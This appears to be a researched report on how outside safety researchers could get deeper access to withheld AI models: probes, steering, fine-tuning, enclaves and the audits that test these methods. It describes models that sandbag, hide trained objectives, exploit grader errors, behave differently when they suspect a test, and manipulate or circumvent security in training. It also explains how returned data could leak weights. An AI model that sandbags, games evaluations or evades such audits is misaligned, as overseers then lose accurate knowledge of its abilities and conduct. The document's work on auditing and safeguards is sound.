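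Researchers can also use a withheld model to write code, run experiments and check arguments for safety research unrelated to the model itself. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that outside safety groups should have access to the same models as a developer's own staff. These groups include evaluators, university laboratories, grant-makers and people working on cyber-defence, but not the general public or rival developers.

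The argument depends on AI systems doing a growing share of research, so that a group with a weaker model gets less done. It also depends on public models trailing the best internal ones by three to six months, and on faster progress making the same delay a greater disadvantage. If so, equal access might help outside groups more than ten times the staff would. According to the essay, these groups should press for equal access soon, because early decisions about access may be hard to reverse.

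The claim about delay depends on how progress accelerates. Let U(T) be the factor by which the best model at time T speeds up research, and δ the delay before outsiders get it. The advantage of insiders is then

U(T) / U(T − δ)

If U grows exponentially at rate g, this ratio stays constant at e^(gδ). It rises only if U grows faster than exponentially. The essay uses a faster-than-exponential forecast for software research. In June 2028, insiders work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and outsiders three months behind work about twice as fast. By February 2029 the factors are 84 and 9, so the insiders' advantage has grown from 1.4-fold to more than ninefold. According to the essay, this probably overstates the gap for other kinds of work.

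Evidence for that acceleration is limited. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Task length is also only an indirect measure of how much a model speeds up research.

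Even without acceleration, outsiders lose something when a developer never releases its best model. The essay ranks such withholding as the most serious cause of unequal access, ahead of late release, safeguards, cost and the lack of fine-tuning. It predicted that safeguards would matter little, but several researchers disagreed in the comments. One called cyber safeguards "a huge issue" for work on controlling AI systems, and a strategy researcher said that Anthropic's Fable often blocked ordinary document reviews. Another researcher had put about two million tokens of interpretability work through Fable without trouble. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that filters interrupt legitimate safety work unpredictably.

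Permission to study a model does not include permission to use it for other research. For instance, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol for an evaluation did not necessarily let its staff use the model for their daily work. One commenter added that fine-tuning and access to internals matter much more for studying a model than for using it for work.

Cost is a serious objection because the most capable models use scarce computing power. The essay argues that philanthropists could pay if developers charged no markup, and could invest in computing power beforehand to hedge against rising prices. That would cover the cost, but a developer short of computing power would still have to give up some of its own research to serve outsiders.

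The essay relies on identity checks to prevent misuse. That is reasonable for evaluators whom developers already trust with safeguards-off versions, but weaker for the many others on its list. A commenter argued that the actual risk need not rise much if there were about a fifth as many outside users as employees with access.

That argument works for exposure only if outside groups protect their accounts as well as the developer does. An evaluator runs a limited set of tests, but a research group would use the model every day, so more of the model's output would leave the developer and thieves would have more logins to target. In the comments, the essay's author reports that senior employees at AI companies thought outside groups would do best to remove likely obstacles in advance, which would probably mean improving their security. The author doubts this would be enough, because Anthropic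 chose its first Mythos partners for their role in critical infrastructure, not for their security.

The essay also considers a narrower version, in which three to five organisations get equal access and provide most of the benefit. This version is easier to defend because a developer could inspect the security of five organisations and pay attention to how each one used the model, which it could hardly do for everyone on the full list.

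## Safety research that needs activations, gradients or weights

An outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable, according to an Anthropic report cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026). With access to the model's activations, an evaluator can look for this evaluation awareness inside the model and try to reduce it.

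### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe measures how far a model's activations point in a chosen direction. Heidari and colleagues used one to find out whether a model treats a prompt as a test. They took 16 pairs of short prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Let a(x) be the list of activations in one layer at the last token of prompt x. The probe's direction v̂ is the average difference within the pairs, scaled to length one:

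v = (1/16) Σᵢ [a(user promptᵢ) − a(evaluator promptᵢ)],  v̂ = v / ‖v‖

The score of a new prompt x is s(x) = a(x) · v̂, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A higher score means the prompt looks more like real use and less like a test.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, averaging (4, 5, 1) on the user prompts and (1, 5, 5) on the evaluator prompts. The difference is (3, 0, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v̂ = (0.6, 0, −0.8). The two averages score 1.6 and −3.4, so their midpoint, −0.9, can serve as the dividing line. A new prompt with activations (3, 7, 2) scores 0.2 and looks like real use, while one with (2, 6, 5) scores −2.8 and looks like a test. The middle activation has no effect on the score because its average was the same in both groups.

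Heidari and colleagues tried the probe on six models with published weights, comparing real users' conversations with questions from an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the probe scored the real conversation higher than the benchmark question in more than 70% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But when each model answered 1,000 of the honesty questions three times, a second AI model judging the answers found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them.

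Someone who only reads answers would therefore miss most of what the probe detects, though it is unclear what that is. The probe's scores were about as poor as a random direction's at predicting which prompts would lead a model to mention testing. Benchmark questions also differ in style from real conversations, so the probe may partly be responding to that style.

The alternative is to measure a model's awareness of being tested from its outputs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes counting how often a model mentions testing unprompted, and separately prompting it to distinguish evaluations from real use. The first method would miss awareness that the model doesn't mention, and the second would miss it if the model deliberately answered wrongly. To use a probe, a researcher needs the activations of one layer, or only the probe's score if the developer computes it.

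Steering changes the activations while the model is writing:

a′ = a + α·m·v̂

Here m is the typical size of the activations, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. When Heidari and colleagues pushed four of their models towards the "evaluator" side, the judge's rating of how openly the models showed awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can thus influence what a model writes, even though it poorly predicts what the model will write unprompted.

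Safety researchers mostly want to reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested, to find out how it behaves without that suspicion. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but it said it suspected a test more than 80% of the time. Anthropic then suppressed directions in the model's activations related to testing and fiction, one at a time. It found some of them with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often name.

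Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention testing less. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% with the most effective directions but stayed between zero and 5% with the majority. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, which makes it less likely that the strength of the steering alone caused the increase. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering. So awareness of the test probably made Sonnet 4.5 look somewhat better than it was, but it does not account for the whole improvement over Sonnet 4.

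The result does not hold everywhere. In scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 behaved well even with its evaluation awareness suppressed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing awareness did not increase self-preserving behaviour in either of two open-weight models. The directions may also represent more than the concepts they are named for. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering one open-weight model with features for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features for scheming. Anthropic could not rule out that steering had simply damaged its model's reasoning.

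Adding a sentence to the prompt sometimes works better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produces a marker when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero and was more effective than steering. Telling it that it was in deployment worked much less well, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Unlike prompting, steering does not depend on the model accepting what it is told. To steer a model, a researcher needs permission to change its activations during a run but does not need to see its weights.

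### Gradients, fine-tuning and noise

A gradient-guided search looks for an input that makes the model fail. The researcher picks an answer y that the model should refuse to give and tries to lower L = −log p(y | x), where x is her prompt. Inside the model, each token is represented by a list of numbers, e. Replacing it with another token, e′, changes L by roughly

ΔL ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

If a researcher adds 20 tokens to her prompt and the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, there are two million ways to replace one of them. With only query access, she would have to try them one by one. One gradient calculation ranks them all, so she can test the few hundred most promising and repeat. The ranking is approximate because gradients describe tiny changes, and replacing one token with another is a much larger change.

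Gradient-based searches for adversarial prompts often produce apparent gibberish that a person guessing prompts would be very unlikely to find. Casper and colleagues also describe attacks that change the activations directly instead of the text. If a model withstands those, that is stronger evidence about its worst-case behaviour than if it withstands text attacks alone. A search over text needs gradients for the input, but the developer could run it for the researcher and return only the successful prompts. A researcher without gradients can estimate them from many queries, or find an attack on an open-weight model and try it on the withheld one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were transferred from open-weight models.

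Fine-tuning can bring out a model's hidden abilities. A model trained to underperform may do so no matter how it is asked to do its best, but fine-tuning changes the weights that cause the underperformance. If a researcher fine-tunes the model on a single worked example and its score on hundreds of other questions jumps, the model probably had the ability already, because one example could hardly have taught it all those answers. This test requires only a fine-tuning interface.

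Random noise might also expose underperformance. If a model has a fragile mechanism for holding back, small random changes to its weights might break the mechanism before they damage the ability. The researcher adds noise of size σ to the weights, measures accuracy at several sizes, and computes

ξ = maxσ accuracy(σ) / accuracy(0)

A model that scores 40% normally and 50% at its best noise level has ξ = 1.25. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and others (2025) measured this ratio in two models that their colleagues had trained to underperform. It averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were not, with a lot of overlap. Some excess over 1 is unavoidable because the best of many runs is likely to have scored high partly by chance. In models that had only been told to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2, so the method may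 work better on shallow sandbagging than on trained sandbagging.

Querying a model cannot replace adding noise to its weights, but the researcher does not need a copy of the weights. Taylor and colleagues added the noise through LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model, so an interface that accepted such adapters would be enough. The method needs many repeated runs, which would be expensive on long tasks.

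### Comparing versions of a model

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can compare them to find out when a behaviour appeared. Heidari and colleagues compared four checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family. The probe could already separate tests from real use in the base model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant. The direction changed when the developers fine-tuned the model on example answers, then hardly changed in the next two stages. In the smaller model, signs of awareness in the answers rose from 0.5% to 3.7% during that first stage. Researchers who saw only the answers would have noticed the rise, but not that the model already distinguished tests from real use internally.

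Anthropic used a method that needs only the logits that two versions give to each possible next token:

z(amplified) = z(new) + α·[z(new) − z(old)]

This exaggerates whatever changed between the versions. Suppose the odds of one word against another were 1 to 10,000 in the old version and 1 to 1,000 in the new one. With α = 1 they become 1 to 100, so a behaviour too rare to show up in ordinary sampling might appear. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned testing more often and earlier in its answers. Researchers need full logits from both versions on the same text to use this method, and an ordinary API does not return them.

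| Research task | What the researcher computes | Least access that suffices | Closest substitute with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | How far activations point in one direction | Activations from one layer, or the score alone | Counting mentions of testing |
| Steering against evaluation awareness | Behaviour after a change to the activations | Permission to read and change selected activations | Telling the model that it is not in a test |
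| Gradient-guided search | Which input changes make failure more likely | Gradients for the input | Trial and error, or attacks found on open models |
| Bringing out concealed ability | Score after training on a few examples | Fine-tuning through an interface | Better prompts |
| Noise in the weights | Best accuracy across noise levels | An interface that accepts changes to the weights | None |
| Comparing behaviour across checkpoints | Differences in answers | Queries to old versions | The same |
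| Amplifying differences between checkpoints | Exaggerated logits | Full logits from both versions | Very large samples from each |
| Comparing internals across checkpoints | Changes in directions or features | Activations from both versions | None |

None of these tasks strictly requires possession of the weights.

### The argument against query-only audits

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. They reason that nobody can test every input, so no finite number of good answers proves that the model never fails. If 10,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.03%. But she still doesn't know whether the model fails when given a secret phrase that would never turn up in her sample.

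They add that researchers cannot tell from queries alone whether a behavior comes from the model or from a filter around it. A developer can solve this by switching the filters off, so it is a reason for better query access more than for access to internals.

Another argument for access to internals is that query results can mislead. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without correcting the underlying fault, and a model's explanation of its answer often does not match how it reached it. Whether internals help depends on how hard they are to manipulate. Taylor and colleagues found that odd habits such as double negatives could set off a probe for deception, even though nobody had trained the models against it.

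The central premise is that access to internals lets auditors do things that queries do not, such as run stronger attacks, uncover dormant abilities and sometimes collect evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model flatters users according to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had said she was liberal or conservative, the model would have no basis for treating the two differently. Queries could never support such a strong conclusion. In practice it is hard to show that no classifier could succeed, and Casper and colleagues accept that thorough analysis of large models is unsolved.

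They also argue that developers can offer this access while keeping the weights on their own servers, so the added risk of a leak is comparable to that of existing practices.

Access to a model's internals does not necessarily help auditors find more problems. They can still send queries, so they lose no options, but their time is limited, and they may spend hours on a bad tool that would have been better spent on a good one.

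### What deeper access found in practice

In an early test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the program that graded its answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three teams succeeded. The fourth could only query the model. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result does not show which of the two mattered.

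In AISI's sandbagging games, the auditors had the weights but no training data. A red team prepared five models. Two of them performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers prove that the ability was there. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks, and its password was a change in the indentation of the list of tools. The remaining three models were harmless, but two had distracting habits and the third was a small model padded with useless layers to look large.

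A blue team then spent 160 person-hours looking for the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, but could not train the models or compute gradients. It classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than the two or three expected from random guessing. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that Cedar, which was a sandbagger, was the only one fit to deploy. The probes had flagged Cedar, but the team did not trust them enough to act on the result.

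The blue team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single worked example improved its performance so much that the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one harmless model. But it dropped its correct suspicion of Oak because training on other tasks did not improve Oak's hacking score. In the end, it judged two of the five models correctly.

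With only five models and one team, the step from one to two means little. The fine-tuning result is more informative. Training on one correct example of the task fully restored the hidden ability in both sandbaggers, although the blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak and the researchers confirmed that result only afterwards. The same training also raised a harmless model's score on a science test by ten percentage points. On the hacking tasks, it raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Fine-tuning is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving or measuring it, but removing it is usually enough for an evaluator who needs to know what a model can do.

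Sheshadri and colleagues cite the games as evidence that black-box access was not enough to catch sandbaggers. It wasn't, but the blue team also had access to activations when it performed so badly. The games are stronger evidence for giving researchers access to fine-tuning than to activations. However, fine-tuning may recover abilities more easily from a password-locked model than from one that hides them for its own reasons. On the other hand, the red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the blue team had no reasoning about sandbagging to read. A model that had to reason about whether to sandbag might reveal its sandbagging in that reasoning.

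### When queries did better

*AuditBench* compares tools one at a time on a much larger set of models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it. Then they trained each model not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method.

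The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
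| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used no internals. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools made the agent slightly worse than it was with chat alone. Steering towards honesty was harmful because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

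This suggests that deeper access does not always improve an audit, but it does not show that internals are useless. The query tools did not improve the audits until a helper model generated varied prompts for them, whereas the sparse autoencoders and similar tools mostly worked from the activations on 50 generic prompts. Part of the gap may come from the helper rather than the kind of access. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often had the right evidence and failed to use it. When the agent audited a model that wrote code to fool its tests, the autoencoder identified features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better auditor might have got more out of the same tool.

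Access to internals helped a lot on some models. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders and 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two query tools. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

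The successful query tools also require more access than an ordinary account provides. A chat service wraps each message in fixed formatting that marks who is speaking. To make the model continue raw text or write the user's side of the conversation, the auditor has to control that formatting. A developer could grant control of the formatting without exposing any activations, and on this evidence it may be the most valuable addition to plain queries for finding hidden behaviours. It would probably help less with finding hidden abilities, since AISI's blue team tried having the models write the user's side and learned nothing useful.

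### Internals or training data

The query tools in *AuditBench* seem to work largely by getting the model to reproduce its training data. Raw text completion found the hidden behaviour in 86.6% of runs on models that were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession, but it helped far less with those trained on conversations. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the auditing agent made it write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped in this case.

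If so, an auditor with the training data could search it directly for the behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful and child-abuse-related material in widely used training sets, which nobody could have established by inspecting a model.

No one has measured how much access to internals and access to training data each contribute. Marks and colleagues gave the successful teams both, while AISI's blue team and the *AuditBench* agent had internals but no data. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give the same models to four groups: one with queries only, one with queries and internals, one with queries and data, and one with all three. Access to the data is probably less useful for finding behaviours that emerge from training without appearing in the data, and those may be more worrying. The *AuditBench* models all had deliberately implanted behaviours.

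### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can do whatever they like with them. A researcher without access to a withheld model can develop her methods on an open one, and much of what she learns will carry over. Researchers build probes the same way for any model of this general design. Demonstrations that something is possible are also informative about other models. If a 70-billion-parameter model can hide its ability without leaving a trace in its transcripts, evaluators should assume that a stronger model can as well. Some attacks developed on open models also work directly on withheld ones, as they did on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

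The specific directions and measurements do not carry over from one model to another. A probe is a list of numbers that has meaning only for one layer of one model, so researchers have to rebuild it for each model. Heidari and colleagues found large differences even among the six open models. In the biggest, the last-token probe worked in the earliest layers and then fell to about chance. Steering had a much larger effect on the smaller Olmo model than on the larger one. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), larger models respond less to a test's format and more to its context than smaller models do, so a method tuned on a small model could target the wrong cue in a larger one.

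Steering experiments on open models can mislead researchers about closed ones. Suppressing awareness of being tested did not increase bad behaviour in the two open models in the self-preservation study, but it did in some of Anthropic's scenarios with Sonnet 4.5. The tests were different, so the comparison is loose, but a researcher who had tried only the open models might have concluded that this awareness hardly affects test results.

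The best open models also usually trail the best closed ones, so they are probably further behind a withheld model than the three to six months that the mid-2026 essay on third-party access estimated for public models in general. The models in published experiments are older still. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of *AuditBench* and of both sandbaggers in AISI's final game, came out in December 2024, more than a year before *AuditBench* appeared.

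Some questions are only about the withheld model's own training history. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that flagged training transcripts in which particular features were unusually active. The system found episodes in which the model engaged in strategic manipulation or circumvented security measures. An outsider could build the same system for an open model, but it would not find those episodes.

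## Giving deeper access without releasing the weights

In February 2023, Meta sent copies of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites the leak as a case of accidental exposure. A developer can avoid this risk by letting researchers run experiments on the model without giving them the weights.

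### Running a researcher's code remotely

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service supported by the US National Science Foundation, already works this way for open-weight models. Its users could download the weights, but few have the hardware to run the largest models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe the service and nnsight, the software library researchers use to reach it, in *NNsight and NDIF*. They also surveyed 184 papers on model internals and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied weak models, even after much stronger open ones had come out.

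Researchers write their experiments in Python, much as they would if the model were on their own machines. In one demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B is given the prompt "The truth is the" and three activations in one layer are set to 10, which inverts the meaning of the model's answer.

The nnsight library records the experiment as a graph instead of running it on her computer. The graph lists the values the experiment reads from the model, the calculations it performs on them and where it writes the results back. The graph cannot contain loops. For example, an experiment cannot read layer 40 and use the result to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 40 depends on layer 10. The library can catch some mistakes in advance by checking that the lists of numbers have compatible sizes.

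The library then sends the graph to NDIF, which accepts requests only from people the model's provider has authorised. A very large model is split across many processors, so each processor receives the whole graph but handles only its share of the weights. The processors run the model and insert the researcher's steps where she asked. Her changes apply only to her run, so other people can use the same loaded model at the same time. The server then returns the values she marked to be saved.

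NDIF lets researchers choose what to save. A developer with a withheld model would have to restrict that choice, because someone who could save anything could save the weights. The graph makes this restriction easier to enforce, since software can check a list of known mathematical operations more easily than an arbitrary program. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this approach with Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for inspecting models, which runs arbitrary code and so needs a separate copy of the model for each user.

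Remote execution adds a small, roughly constant delay. In tests on models of up to 66 billion weights, NDIF ran a standard experiment faster than a dedicated machine for models with about 3 billion weights or more. It also saved the time needed to load the model. These tests measured speed, not whether a hostile user could extract the weights.

A developer would also have to adapt the system to its own software. The nnsight library works with models written in PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework, but a withheld model may depend on private code. To write an experiment, researchers need an outline of the model's layers, which developers often keep secret.

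### What the server may return

Suppose a researcher wants to train a probe that detects evaluation awareness in a withheld model. She sends 10,000 prompts and chooses a layer with 8,192 activations, which the server reads at the last token of each prompt. At two bytes per number, the two possible results have very different sizes:

All activations: 10,000 × 8,192 × 2 = 163,840,000 bytes, or about 164 megabytes

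Finished probe: 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 kilobytes

The larger file is 164 megabytes. It would take less than three seconds to send over one of the networks on which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested NDIF, which carried about 60 megabytes a second. The reason to hold the activations back is to keep the weights secret. A file that size has room for an entire 8,192 × 8,192 block of weights, and even genuine activations can help an outsider work out weights.

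| What the server returns | Size | What the researcher can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 164 MB | Train other probes, change the labels, look for patterns she did not expect |
| One probe score per prompt | 20 KB | Find the prompts that the probe gets wrong |
| The finished probe | 16 KB | Compare its direction with other directions, or send it back for use in steering |
| Accuracy on new prompts | A few bytes | Learn whether the probe works |

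With only the finished probe, she has to ask the server to score each new prompt, because scoring requires the prompt's activations. If the probe fails, she cannot tell whether she mislabelled some prompts, chose the wrong layer or needed a more complicated classifier. If it succeeds, it may still be responding to the style of test questions, as Heidari and colleagues feared about theirs. She could check this by sorting the activations by style instead, but she doesn't have them.

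Some of this loss is easy to repair. The server could return the probe, its scores and its accuracy in less than 40 kilobytes. It could also train a probe on each of 100 layers and return them all in 1.6 megabytes, so she doesn't have to guess the right layer. It could keep the activations for a few weeks and let her submit follow-up experiments. She would still struggle to find things she had not thought to look for, because that often requires browsing the raw data.

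Small results can also carry more than the developer intended. If a researcher builds a probe from average differences, as Heidari and colleagues did, but puts only one prompt in each group, the "probe" is just the difference between two sets of raw activations. The server could require large groups, but a researcher who obtains group averages can get round that rule by running the experiment twice and leaving out one prompt the second time. If m₁ is the average over n prompts and m₂ the average over the remaining n − 1, the activations of the missing prompt are

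a = n·m₁ − (n − 1)·m₂

Rounding limits this trick. In a common two-byte format, each number can be off by about one part in 2,000, and the formula multiplies that error by n. With ten prompts, the result is accurate to about 1% of the average. With 10,000 prompts, the error can exceed the value she wants. A server that returned more precise numbers would lose this protection, so it would need to detect nearly identical requests.

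A dishonest researcher who can write her own code has an easier method, which is to copy 8,192 weights and label them a probe. At 16 kilobytes per run, she would need 8,192 runs to take one 8,192 × 8,192 block of weights and about 120 million to take a trillion weights. Stealing the whole model this way would be conspicuous, but she might be able to take a valuable part unnoticed.

The developer can prevent that substitution by offering a fixed menu of operations, such as "train a linear probe on these prompts at this layer", and running its own code for each. A menu needs little review, but it excludes any method the developer has not built. Letting researchers submit their own code preserves more research value, but someone has to check that code. A reasonable compromise would be a menu for routine work and human review for the rest, although new methods would then always take longest to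 approve.

### Fine-tuning interfaces

A fine-tuning interface lets a researcher train a model using a set of options the service provides. She uploads examples and chooses settings such as the number of training steps, and the service checks her file before training begins.

The service does not need to make a full copy of the model for her. With a LoRA adapter, it leaves each original block of weights W alone and trains two thin blocks, B and A:

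W′ = W + B·A

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 262,000 weights, or 0.4% as many. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite several systems that serve many such adapters in parallel. Keeping the adapter separate also limits the damage if a user trains the model to behave badly. Hurel and colleagues warn that deliberate changes to a model can affect everyone who uses it afterwards, but an adapter affects only the requests that use it.

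The file check causes trouble for safety research because an evaluator trying to remove refusals or reveal a concealed ability may upload the same examples as someone planning to misuse the model. Limiting the number of examples would not help much, since one worked example was enough to restore the hidden ability in AISI's sandbagging models. The developer therefore has to exempt approved researchers from the check and rely on having chosen them well. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with both fine-tuning access and access to the safety filters could learn how to bypass the safeguards, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked.

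The training log can leak information too. Researchers need to see the error at each step to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the training run failed. But the error is L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the uploaded answer, so anyone who sees L can compute p = exp(−L). If the service reports the error for each example before it changes any weights, a researcher can upload one-word answers and work out the original model's output probabilities, even if the ordinary interface hides them. Reporting an average over many examples would reveal less, but it would also make faulty examples harder to find.

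### Supervised rooms

A developer can also let researchers use the model on site. Charnock and colleagues suggest a supervised room for reading sensitive documents, and the same room could hold a terminal connected to the model. Other industries also use escorts, incident reports, and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' own devices.

The researcher would leave her devices outside, log in to a temporary account and run whatever code the developer allowed, while the system recorded her actions. She could look through all 164 megabytes of activations and test anything odd right away. Before she left, a staff member would check her notes and any files she wanted to take. She would probably be allowed to take the probe, but she would have to leave the activations behind.

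A supervised room preserves more research value than a server that returns only the probe, because the developer limits what visitors take away, not what they see. It scales poorly because each visitor needs, perhaps for weeks, a place in the room, a supervisor and an engineer who can help when the tools fail. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack staff experienced in running such safeguards, or may need them elsewhere. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. A room also cannot control what a visitor remembers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies might inadvertently carry know-how from one to another.

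### Keeping the test questions secret as well

All these methods let the developer see the evaluator's questions, which could leak into later training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

They propose running the test in a secure enclave, a computer whose processor encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory each time the enclave starts, and destroys that key when the enclave stops.

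Before either side sends anything secret, both need to know which software the enclave is running. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and signs it. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If the source code is public and building it always gives the same result, anyone can work out the right hash. Each side also includes a fresh random number in its request, so nobody can pass off an old signed hash as a new one.

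The evaluation then proceeds as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Each side can share a fake model or fake questions so that the other can write and test its code.
3. Both upload their real files and code through encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the run.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should get them, and shuts down.

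The review is difficult because the code may be secret. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an approved list. The list allows multiplying two blocks of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. This stops hidden code from sending data out directly, but the agreed results still leave the enclave and can carry extra information, as a probe can. An enclave therefore needs the same limits on returned data as an ordinary server.

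### The enclave pilots

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software called PySyft for this kind of collaboration, tested the idea with staff from AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used GPT-2 in place of an Anthropic model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's secret questions. The enclave ran on one type of advanced Nvidia processor, the H100. With everyone on one call, writing and approving the code and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing time. The researcher could see the model's full architecture.

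That pilot tested the procedure without putting anyone's secrets at risk. Two tests that Google announced in August 2026 involved real secrets. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model on its own questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

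Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was already public, and the evaluators worked only with its answers, not its activations. Trask and colleagues publish neither the number of questions nor the model's scores. The tests therefore show that two organisations can agree to use an enclave for real secrets, but they provide little evidence of how well an enclave would support research on a model's internals.

The protection was also weaker than in the full design. Google could not rewrite the model to use only open-source components in the time available, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system either, because Google builds it with private signing keys. A Google service both signed and checked the report of what software was running. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer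 collude, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions.

Even a complete design can fail through an oversight. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of an enclave system that lets WhatsApp apply AI to encrypted messages. The audit found several flaws that undermined users' privacy, which Meta then fixed. Any input that the signed report does not cover can give an attacker a way into the system.

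### Cost and use on withheld models

Enclaves add little computing overhead on modern hardware. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, citing Nvidia, which sells the chips. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports an added delay of just under 1% in an unaudited prototype running a 32-billion-weight model with long inputs. Older designs without graphics processors are much more limited. Slides published by USENIX, a computing association, describe a Google system that analyses private data with a 4-billion-weight model and would have difficulty running models with more than 20 billion weights.

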